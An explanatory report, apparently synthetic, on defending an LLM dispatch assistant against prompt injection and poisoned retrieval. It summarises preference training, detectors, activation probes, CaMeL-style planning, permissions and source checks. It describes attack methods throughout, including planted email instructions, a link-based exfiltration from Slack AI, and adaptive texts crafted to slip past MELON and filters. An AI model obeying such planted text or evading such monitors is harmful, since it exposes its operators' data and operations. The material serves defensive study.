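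The method depends on the operator's software correctly identifying untrusted text. If a dispatcher pastes a stranger's email into the question box, the software will mark the email as the dispatcher's own words.

### Preferred and rejected answers

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely, but a model can write so many different texts that this does little to make the attacker's answer less likely. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on both answers, teaching them to prefer the right one. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function. The data describes the function's task, which is to determine whether a number is prime, but also contains a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Each planted question comes from another training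 example that already includes its answer, so nobody has to write the rejected answers by hand.

Training then minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the same probability before this training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1. Comparing p with p₀ keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

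Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training leaves the preferred answer as likely as before but lowers the rejected answer's log probability by 20, the bracket becomes 20, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. In the experiments on Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected answers fell to about −140 with StruQ and to about −300 with SecAlign.

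This made automated attacks much less successful. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest attack worked 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The rates for Mistral 7B were 89%, 27% and 1%. An attack counted as successful only if the reply began with the attacker's chosen word, which is easier than making an agent send out cargo lists. Answer quality did not fall on a general test.

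### The cost to ordinary work

That test of answer quality missed a serious problem with agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, and the model then completed almost no tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces described earlier.

| Result for Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
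| Ordinary web-browsing tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo hijacks, fixed attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Success of a gradient attack on simple text tasks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent, the user's request comes after the standing instructions, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply. SecAlign's hijacking rate of 0% is therefore misleading, because an agent that does almost nothing would rarely follow a planted instruction either.

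Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also uses answers from the model being trained as training examples, whereas SecAlign used an older model's answers. Llama 3.3 70B completed more AgentDojo tasks with this training than without it, but that gain is specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call or had repeated the same calls. Qwen3.6-27B is more typical. It completed 89.7% of tasks before the training and 87.6% after it, while its hijacking rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

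Operators of open-weight models can apply this training themselves or download a model that already has it. SecAlign needed four data-centre processors to train less than 0.5% of the weights in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Operators can also use the weights to set a model anywhere between its original and defended versions without further training. But an attacker with the same weights can run the gradient attack, which still worked almost half the time. Participants in the Gray Swan contest also got past the defence in the 70-billion-parameter version without using its weights.

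### Filters on incoming text

A detector is a separate program that examines text before the assistant acts on it. Simple ones search for suspicious phrases, while others are small language models trained on examples of attacks. Both can have trouble distinguishing attacks from ordinary instructions. Port notices, for example, often tell ships to contact the harbour master or stay out of a channel.

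In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) tried to solve this by having the detector read the user's question together with the retrieved text. For example, a command to delete earlier output may belong in a disk tool's manual but not in a news item. The detector has about half a billion parameters, so a firm can run it on its own hardware without sending email to an outside service.

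Rai used a larger model to write and label 5,233 examples, and a second one to label them again without seeing the original labels. The two models agreed on 95% of the examples. The table shows results for 659 test examples on which they agreed.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | – |
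| Phrase filter | 68.8% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | – |

Rai also wrote pairs of examples in which the same sentence is harmless in one context and an attack in the other. The new detector labelled both examples correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier and 17.5% for the phrase filter.

These results probably overstate the new detector's performance. Its training and test examples came from the same source, and excluding examples on which the two models disagreed removed some of the hardest cases. Rai does not claim that the detector can resist an attacker who adapts. The detector also caught almost none of the forged passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain false information but no instructions.

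Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the shipping firm's software checks 100,000 passages a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages:

real alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Reviewing every alarm would take one person more than eight hours a day at 30 seconds each. With Rai's rates, the detector would raise about 2,600 false alarms for 9.9 real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless passage in 10,500. Malicious passages may also be rarer than in this example. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on fewer than one web page in 100,000, and most of those injections were not malicious.

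If the firm deleted flagged passages automatically, it would lose 1,000 genuine ones a day, perhaps including the notice that berth 4 is closed. It could instead let the assistant read a flagged passage but switch off the assistant's tools until it has answered. A false alarm would then slightly inconvenience the dispatcher. A real attack could still distort the answer, but it couldn't make the assistant send an email.

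### Reading the model's activations

An operator with the weights can also look for signs of an attack inside the model. As the model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether something is wrong. In its simplest form, it computes

probability of an attack = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and w and b are values learned from examples with and without planted instructions. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues look for "task drift" in *Get My Drift?* (2025), by examining how activations change when the model reads outside text. Customers of a closed model normally receive only its output, so they can't build a probe unless the developer gives them access to the activations.

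The classifier that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion is also a probe. Its readings predicted which attacks would succeed, so activations seem to contain a useful warning. The researchers did not test the classifier as an alarm on a live system.

Probes face the same base-rate problem as text filters. The firm would also need to retrain its probe after fine-tuning or compressing the model, because both can change the activations. An attacker with the same weights can build a similar probe and discard any email it flags. The attacker's probe won't match the firm's exactly, but the firm would need to test how much protection that difference gives.

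### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

An operator can instead assume that some text will fool the model and prevent that text from determining which actions the assistant takes. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It follows what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

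Suppose a dispatcher writes, "If berth 4 is closed, send the noon arrival to berth 7." The privileged model would write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch the latest notices about berth 4.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they say the berth is open or closed.
3. If the result is "closed", call the rerouting tool for the noon arrival, with berth 7 as the destination.

If one of the notices contains an instruction to email the cargo lists to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it. But that model can only return an answer for step 2, and the program has no step that sends email. Even a skilled attacker who has the published weights can't add one, because the model that writes the program never receives the attacker's text.

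Some requests depend on outside data for their details. A dispatcher might ask the assistant to send a cargo list to the address in the terminal company's latest email, which an attacker could have forged. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL runs the program in a custom interpreter, which tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call. If the firm's policy allowed cargo lists to go only to addresses in its customer register, the interpreter would stop the assistant from sending one to the attacker's address.

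| Request | What planted text can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether berth 4 is open | Add an email or a rerouting order | Make the answer wrong |
| Send the noon arrival to berth 7 if berth 4 is closed | Choose another ship or destination | Cause the diversion with a false closure notice |
| Send the cargo list to the address in an email | Send it outside the customer register | Substitute another customer's address |

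CaMeL is less suitable when the steps depend on what the assistant finds. If a dispatcher asks the assistant to do whatever the port authority's latest email requires, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email. The firm would have to refuse such requests, have a person choose the steps, or give up the protection.

Papers differ on how much designs like CaMeL reduce an assistant's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a modest loss of usefulness and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. The firm's loss would depend on how often its dispatchers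 make requests that the assistant can plan in advance.

The tool filter, a simpler relative of CaMeL, selects the tools a request needs before the assistant reads any outside text, and disables the rest. For a question about berth 4, it would leave the email tool off. However, planted text can still make the assistant misuse any tool that remains on, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure.

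### Permissions, approval and outbound limits

The firm can reduce the damage from a successful hijack without redesigning the assistant. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires. Summarising the inbox doesn't require the ability to reroute ships, and rerouting ships doesn't require last week's cargo lists, so the firm could give these jobs to two assistants with separate logins.

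Least privilege can't prevent an attacker from misusing access that the assistant needs. In the Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work. An agent that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, and that permission was enough to make a user miss a contract deadline.

An operator can decide which permissions to remove by testing harmful actions one by one. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of five actions on a model from 2024, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the success rate and potential damage varied widely between actions. When the evaluators tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The higher figure is more relevant to an inbox to which an attacker can send any number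 of emails.

Human approval works best for rare actions that are hard to reverse. Dispatchers who have to approve every email will probably start approving them without reading them. The approval screen should take details such as the ship's name, current destination and new destination directly from the tool call. The assistant's summary could be part of the attack, since the Gray Swan participants had to make agents hide what they had done. Dziemian and colleagues add that a full record of an agent's tool calls is usually too long and complex for people to check effectively.

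Outbound limits control where the assistant can send data. The firm can block the assistant's server from connecting to any address outside a short list, and its mail server can reject messages from the assistant to unknown recipients. Each rule works even if an attacker completely controls the model, as long as the assistant can't change it.

Data can also leave through the assistant's answer. *SecAlign* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in 2024 on Slack AI, an assistant for the workplace messaging service Slack. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague asked the assistant about confidential information in a private channel, it retrieved both the instruction and the private message, then produced a link with the information encoded in the address. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker. Blocking the assistant's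 own connections wouldn't have prevented this, because the request came from the colleague's browser. The shipping firm should therefore also remove links to unknown sites from the assistant's answers.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the low attack success rates reported for training and filters come from tests with fixed attacks, which aren't adapted to the system being tested. Tailored attacks can succeed much more often. In CAISI's test, the best existing attack hijacked the model in 11% of cases, while one developed specifically for that model succeeded in 81%, on tasks the attackers hadn't used during development.

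Nasr and colleagues applied the same idea to 12 published defences, ten of them against prompt injection, and broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

For the AgentDojo tests, Nasr and colleagues used a language model to write planted texts, scored how well each worked, and had the model improve them over up to 800 tries. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B. Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of that model, and the other defences add instructions, filters or checks around the original model.

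| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters around untrusted text) | 39% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 54% | 25% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| ProtectAI filter | 29% | 31% | 94% |
| PromptGuard filter | 58% | 35% | 99% |
| Model Armor filter | 51% | 33% | 82% |
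| PIGuard filter | 31% | 1% | 61% |
| MELON | 58% | 23% | 95% |

PIGuard resisted hidden instructions best but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. StruQ, which the researchers tested separately on simpler tasks, failed in every case. Most of the texts that got past it imitated the operator's instructions.

Attackers can exploit the design of a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the retrieved text. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the text as containing an instruction. The attackers' program found texts that gave a harmful instruction but told the agent to ignore it when summarising, so the second run did not repeat the tool calls.

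The attackers in this study could see how the agent responded to each attempt and, when testing filters, how confident the filter was. The shipping firm's competitor would lack these advantages. But Llama's weights are published and several of the filters can also be downloaded, so the competitor could privately set up much the same test.

These defences can still make attacks harder. In the scenarios that the program eventually broke, it made a median of 14 tries before its first success against the undefended Llama and 37 against Meta-SecAlign. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In one scenario, MELON lowered the share of successful attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. However, in the 29 scenarios where people could be compared with the program, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. A filter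 may therefore stop a careless attacker but not a patient one, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for that limited purpose.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL, tool filters and similar designs out of their study because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, where the system would have chosen its steps before reading the planted text. Their results also don't apply to a mail server that rejects unknown recipients, since the wording of an email can't change which recipients the server accepts. These protections can fail in other ways, for example through a bug in CaMeL's interpreter or a policy that allows too much. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such designs on tasks where the right steps depend partly on what the agent reads. At the shipping firm, one such task would be "Deal with this morning's emails."

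## How can an operator check that live information is true?

An operator usually can't observe the facts behind live information, but it can check who published a claim, whether separate observers support it and whether it is still current. It can also require more checks before acting on a claim than before displaying it. Defences against hidden instructions don't make these checks. An email that says "Berth 4 reopened at 11:30" contains no instruction for the shipping firm's assistant, so SecAlign, CaMeL and a detector trained on commands would all let the claim reach the answer, even if it were false.

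Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that neither detecting injections nor aligning the model prevents someone from poisoning the collection. Only four of the 56 defence papers in their survey focus mainly on protecting or repairing the stored knowledge, while 42 attack papers describe attacks that start by planting something in it. Filters for suspicious wording don't solve this problem. As *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out, attackers write planted passages to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so a filter that checks only the text relies on material the attacker controls.

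### Proof of origin

The firm can check a claim's origin as soon as its software collects the data.

| Check | What it proves | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed feed | The holder of the port authority's key approved this exact notice | An honest mistake, a stolen key or an old notice sent again |
| Authenticated connection | The page came unaltered from a server that controls that web address | A break-in at the site, or a comment from a reader |
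| Allow-list | The firm has chosen to trust this source | Anything false that a listed source publishes |
| Content credentials | Who signed a photo or video, and which edits they recorded | A genuine photo with a false caption |

A port authority can sign each notice with a private key, just as a developer signs a model file. The firm's software then rejects the notice if anyone has changed it. *RAGShield* (2026) describes a system that verifies the signatures on government documents when they enter the collection. However, an attacker who saved Monday's genuine notice that berth 4 was open could send it again on Tuesday, and its signature would still be valid. The signed text should therefore include an issue time and a serial number, so the software can refuse any notice older than the last one it accepted.

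An authenticated connection, such as the HTTPS that most websites use, protects a page only while it travels from the server. If a news site reprints a port's notice, HTTPS proves that the reprint came from the news site, but only the port's own digital signature could prove that the wording is the port's.

An allow-list blocks unapproved sources, but the operator should list specific feeds and pages rather than whole sites, because a trusted site may also carry readers' comments. The operator also has to review the list, since somebody else may buy a listed domain if it lapses.

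Content credentials are signed records attached to a photo or video, usually under a standard from the industry group C2PA. A terminal company's photo of an empty quay could have valid credentials even if the caption names the wrong berth. Missing credentials prove little, because many cameras don't add them and many websites remove them.

All these checks can succeed when the information is false. If a clerk at the port types 4 instead of 14, the firm will receive an authentic, signed notice with the wrong number. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 came from the Associated Press's real account, so an allow-list and an authenticated connection would have accepted it. A signature check might have exposed it if the agency had kept its signing key on a separate machine, because controlling the account wouldn't have let the attacker sign the message.

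Origin checks still greatly reduce the number of people who can deceive the assistant, as long as the software keeps each passage labeled with its origin. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, a method that adds signals of a source's authority to the retrieval score. At the shipping firm, this would favor the official notice over a stranger's email on the same subject.

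An operator can also compare some claims with an official list of values. *RAGShield* extracts numerical claims from documents and checks them against a registry built from sources such as tax and benefit agencies. The paper reports that this adds about 8 milliseconds per question with a registry of roughly 50,000 claims. Someone has to update the registry whenever an agency changes a value, so it would suit berth depths and harbour fees better than this morning's closures. If the port publishes a table of berth statuses, though, the firm's software can read a berth's status directly from the table instead of using a model to extract it from prose.

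### Answering from each passage separately

Where there is no official table, the firm can compare several reports. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system built to do this safely. Ordinary RAG puts all the passages into one context window, where a single forgery can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG gives the model one passage at a time and then combines the replies, so a planted passage, even one containing a hidden instruction, can corrupt only the reply to that passage.

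In the simplest version, the replies vote. Suppose the firm retrieves ten passages about berth 4. Eight lead to the reply "closed", one leads to "open" and one doesn't mention the berth's status. If an attacker replaces r of the eight correct passages with forgeries, "closed" has 8 − r votes and "open" has 1 + r. The result stays the same as long as

8 − r > 1 + r

With three replacements, the vote is still 5 to 4 for "closed", but a fourth changes it to 5 to 4 for "open". The firm can therefore tolerate three forgeries without knowing which passages they are.

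Recent events have few reports, so the margin is much smaller. If only two passages mention the closure and none contradicts them, the condition becomes 2 − r > r, and replacing one passage produces a tie. An attacker who can only add passages needs two forgeries for a tie and three to win. Adding passages is easier than altering the port's notice, and three emails would be enough to win.

Open-ended answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "closed until 18:00" and "shut for dredging", can mean nearly the same thing. RobustRAG's keyword method counts how many replies contain each important word, keeps the words that pass a threshold, and asks the model to answer from those words alone. With the paper's settings for short answers and nine usable replies, a word passes if at least two replies contain it. If one reply already contains "open" by mistake, a single forgery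 could therefore get the word past the threshold, and the model would see both "closed" and "open" without their counts.

Another method is to run the model on each passage separately and add up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, which limits how much a forged passage can influence the output. The method needs access to these probabilities, which an operator with the weights always has.

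For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that no single planted passage would change a correct answer. They tested samples of 100 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. They could prove this for 69 to 71% of multiple-choice news questions, depending on the model. The share fell to 31 to 38% for short-answer news questions and 26 to 36% for Natural Questions.

These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the system did better against actual attacks. A PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 37 to 80% of short-answer questions without the defence and 3 to 15% with it. When there was no attack, the defence usually changed accuracy little, but answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The guarantee no longer held when five of the ten passages were forged.

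### Later methods and their limits

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep more of the information that keyword counting loses. It also answers from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of replies for contradictions, and the system finds the largest group of passages whose replies don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads the full text of the chosen passages.

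With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, this produced much better long answers than RobustRAG, scoring 80.1 out of 100 on biographies compared with 61.2. Under attack, an injected instruction did more harm in the top-ranked of ten passages, where it reduced accuracy on Natural Questions from 66% to 59.6%, than in the lowest-ranked, where accuracy fell only to 65.4%. The firm could therefore benefit from ranking the port authority's notices first.

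Shen and colleagues' main guarantee applies only if attackers control at most a fifth of the passages and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. In the earlier example of three forged reports and two genuine ones, the system would pick the three forgeries because it gives the size of a group of reports priority over their rank.

Other defences rely on signs that attackers can learn to avoid. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a defence with several layers and found that the first layer depended entirely on one indicator. An attacker could reduce that indicator to zero by leaving out one formatting choice, without any automated search. A system can also have a low attack success rate and still be useless, since one that refuses every question never repeats a falsehood. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a provable limit on the effect of planted passages, therefore sets a minimum accuracy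 that the defence must maintain.

### Copies that look like confirmation

A vote among sources is useful only if they reached their conclusions separately. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) gives an example in which sources vote on where five researchers work. A vote among three independent sources identifies four employers correctly and ties on the fifth. If two more sources copy the least accurate of the three, its errors win the vote and three of the five answers are wrong.

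Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. The researchers then invented people and outlets, and showed four models false claims about those people. The table gives the share of 80 claims that each model accepted as true.

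| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two open-weight models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but also rejected every true claim, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as help with counting. The models had no way to check claims about invented people, and a dispatcher's assistant has much the same problem with this morning's berth closures.

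It is safer to remove the copies before the model sees them. A program that compares wording can find reprints, but it found none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report were new:

novelty = items missing from the earlier report / all items in the later report

If a second article about berth 4 contains ten such items and two are new, its novelty is 0.2. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that people wrote from the same source, because journalists usually add details. A trade reporter who rewrites the port's notice and adds a quotation would still count as a second source.

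Metales and colleagues also inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% for reprints and from 67% to 14% for rewrites, but only to 34% when the rewriter also invented details. The result for reprints is partly circular, because the detector that grouped the copies had also selected the reprints for the test. The share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. The method had almost no effect when two sources told the same lie without copying each other.

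A rule that only requires two sources can fail if a detector misses even one copy, because that copy then looks like a second source. If the detector links each copy to its original 92% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

The firm should therefore trace a report back to whoever observed the event. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) groups sources by the original interview, measurement or dataset, and requires at least two separate origins. By that standard, ten news articles based on one port notice count as one source, and a terminal company whose staff can see the dredger counts as a second.

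Shared mistakes can help reveal copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that independent sources often share true statements but seldom many false ones. If two news pages have repeatedly published the same wrong berth numbers, the firm should count them as one source.

Using several AI agents does not give an operator several sources. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns that agents reading the same corrupted text can reinforce its errors. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) describes a rule that an assistant could follow before saving a claim to a memory that staff share. The rule sends a claim for review when the pieces of evidence supporting it appear to be related to each other.

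### Delays and expiry dates

An operator can wait briefly before using new information, which gives other people time to correct errors. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors reverse many false edits within minutes, but a port feed has far fewer readers and may need a longer wait.

The firm can often wait without harm. Suppose the closure notice appears at 09:10, the ship is due at noon, and its captain needs an hour's warning to change course. The firm can send the order as late as 11:00, so it has 110 minutes to look for confirmation. The software should fetch the notice again just before sending the order, because the assistant will miss a retraction if it is still reading a stored copy.

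Live information needs an expiry time. The dredging notice is valid until 18:00, after which the assistant should report that it has no current notice about berth 4. It shouldn't treat the berth as open, because the work may have overrun.

Expiry dates can also stop a new forgery from outranking an older genuine notice, as it did with the six-hour-old closure notice in the earlier example. The software should keep a signed notice at full score until it expires or the port replaces it. For unsigned pages, the firm should measure age from when it first collected the text and set its own time limit. Xiang and colleagues treat timestamps as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them.

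### Tracing a false answer

To find out why an answer was wrong, the firm needs a record of the passages in the model's input. For each answer, the software should save the passages' full text, their sources, the times it collected them and the model version. It needs the full text as well as the web address because an attacker may have restored the original page a minute later. The firm should restrict access to these records, since they will contain customers' emails.

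*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a method for finding the passages responsible for a wrong answer that a user has reported. The system retrieves the top passages for that question again and asks a language model whether each one leads to the reported answer. It removes those that do, retrieves the next-best passages, and repeats the process until none of the top passages is judged to lead to that answer.

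Suppose a dispatcher reports that the assistant wrongly called berth 4 open. In the example with five retrieved passages, the first round would flag the three forged reports and keep the port's notice and the terminal company's email. The second round would retrieve the three passages that the forgeries had displaced. If none of the five is then flagged, the search ends.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked against three poisoning attacks on three question sets and against two attacks designed to evade it. They also recognise that some wrong answers come from the model's training, in which case there is no planted passage to find. The method doesn't show whether a passage that led to a wrong answer was forged or contains a clerk's typing error, so the firm should check who published it before blocking the source.

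Removing a passage from the index doesn't remove it from the source, so the firm's software would collect the same email or page again ten minutes later unless staff blocked it. Staff would also have to delete any notes the assistant had saved from the passage and review the other answers in which it appeared.

### A graded rule for the shipping firm

The firm can set the evidence it requires according to what the assistant will do with a claim.

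| Evidence | Example | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| An unverified sender or page | A stranger's email says berth 4 has reopened | Display the claim with its source and time, marked as unconfirmed |
| One verified source | A signed notice from the port authority closes berth 4 | Report the closure and suggest a step that is easy to reverse, such as slowing the ship |
| Two verified sources with separate first-hand knowledge | The terminal company's staff also confirm the closure | Send the diversion order, if both reports are still current at the latest useful time |

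A second unverified email doesn't verify the first, because the same person can write both. The second source should be one that an attacker is unlikely to control along with the first. Calling the terminal company on a number the firm already has is better than replying to the email that made the claim.

Wrongly reporting a berth as open is more dangerous than wrongly reporting it as closed, because it could send a ship towards a working dredger instead of just wasting fuel and time. The firm should therefore keep requiring a dispatcher to approve any order that relies on a berth being open, in addition to limiting the assistant's tools.

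A two-source rule will also hold back true reports. In Metales and colleagues' tests, half of the true claims came from a single source, and requiring two sources blocked about half of all true claims. If nobody has confirmed the closure of berth 4 by 11:00, the software should pass the decision to a dispatcher, who can telephone the harbour master.

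## Do the benefits of open weights outweigh these risks?

For an operator that can secure its own servers and limit what its assistant may do, the benefits of an open-weight model can outweigh the extra risk from tampered live information. Whether publishing the model is good for everyone else depends mostly on what hostile users could do with it, and the evidence on that is weaker. Developers and governments have to decide whether anyone should publish the model, while the shipping firm only has to decide whether to run an already published one.

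### In-house or through a service

Suppose the firm compares an open-weight model on its own servers with a closed model that reads the same port notices and emails through a paid service.

| Question | Open-weight model in-house | Closed model through a service |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the emails and cargo lists? | The firm | The firm and the provider |
| Who might notice an attack? | The firm's staff | The firm's staff and the provider |
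| Who can fix the model? | The firm, or anyone it hires | The developer |
| Can the model change without notice? | No, unless someone tampers with the server | Yes, if the provider allows itself to update it |
| Can outsiders test it? | Yes, using the same files | Yes, but only through the service or with the developer's help |

Privacy is the clearest advantage of running the model in-house. The model's developer, even if it is a Chinese company, receives none of the firm's data, because a model file can't send anything without the tools and connections that the firm gives it. A hijacked assistant could misuse those tools, so the firm still needs the outbound limits described earlier.

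The service is better placed to notice attacks because its provider handles requests from many customers, while the shipping firm sees only its own inbox. The provider might see the same malicious email reach several customers and can then block it for everyone. However, the provider can also change the model in ways that suit most customers but make it worse at reading port notices, and the firm might find out only when it gets a wrong answer. An in-house model stays the same until the firm replaces it, so tests are more meaningful, but the firm has to do its own patching.

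Public weights also allow independent tests. Because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, CAISI could run the model on its own servers without showing Z.ai its private test questions. CAISI used a compressed version, as Z.ai appears to do, and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It had to reach the American closed models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions of these models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get.

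Cost is harder to compare. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War As US Firms Flock* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers use both through a service. That figure comes from a congressional investigation that didn't estimate the cost of running a model in-house. A firm whose dispatchers ask a few hundred questions a day could pay more to run a model in-house than to use a service, because its expensive processors would be idle most of the time.

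Some companies already take precautions like those the shipping firm would need. The delivery company DoorDash, which uses Chinese open-weight models, told the investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. According to Uren, DoorDash also checks model files against cryptographic hashes and accepts only secure file formats. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't show how well the precautions work.

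### Marginal risk

A model can be dangerous without its publication making much difference, if people could already do the same harm in other ways. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose judging open release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm with only closed models and existing tools

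In Kapoor and colleagues' method, researchers first identify a specific threat, then assess how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. Next, they look for evidence that open models add to the threat and consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most of the research couldn't establish the marginal risk of open models because it had skipped some of these steps.

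The answer can differ depending on whether the operator is the attacker or the victim.

If the operator wants to cause harm, the added risk of an open-weight model depends on what that person could otherwise do with search engines, closed models and older open-weight models. A closed model's developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Publishing a model's weights removes all of these obstacles, though how much they matter depends on the task. In CAISI's tests, the unmodified GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, so a user with such a task wouldn't need to remove the model's refusals.

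A recent case illustrates how hard the comparison can be. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by an open-weight DeepSeek model. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have succeeded with a closed model or with no language model at all.

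If the operator is the victim, the open-weight model should be compared with a closed model doing the same live-data task. The difference in risk from forged notices is probably small, because PoisonedRAG worked on both kinds of model and a closed model would read the same port feed. The difference in hijacking risk depends on which two models are compared. Suppose attackers send the shipping firm 50 well-designed emails a year, and each has a 3% chance of hijacking the open-weight model and a 1% chance of hijacking the closed one. These rates are invented.

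extra hijacks per year = 50 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 1

If the firm's outbound limits and approval rules make nine out of ten hijacks harmless, the open-weight model adds one harmful hijack every ten years. It could also lead to fewer hijacks than a closed model, since some closed models have been worse at resisting injections than open-weight ones. A full estimate would add the risk of a badly secured server and subtract the risk of a leak at the closed model's provider.

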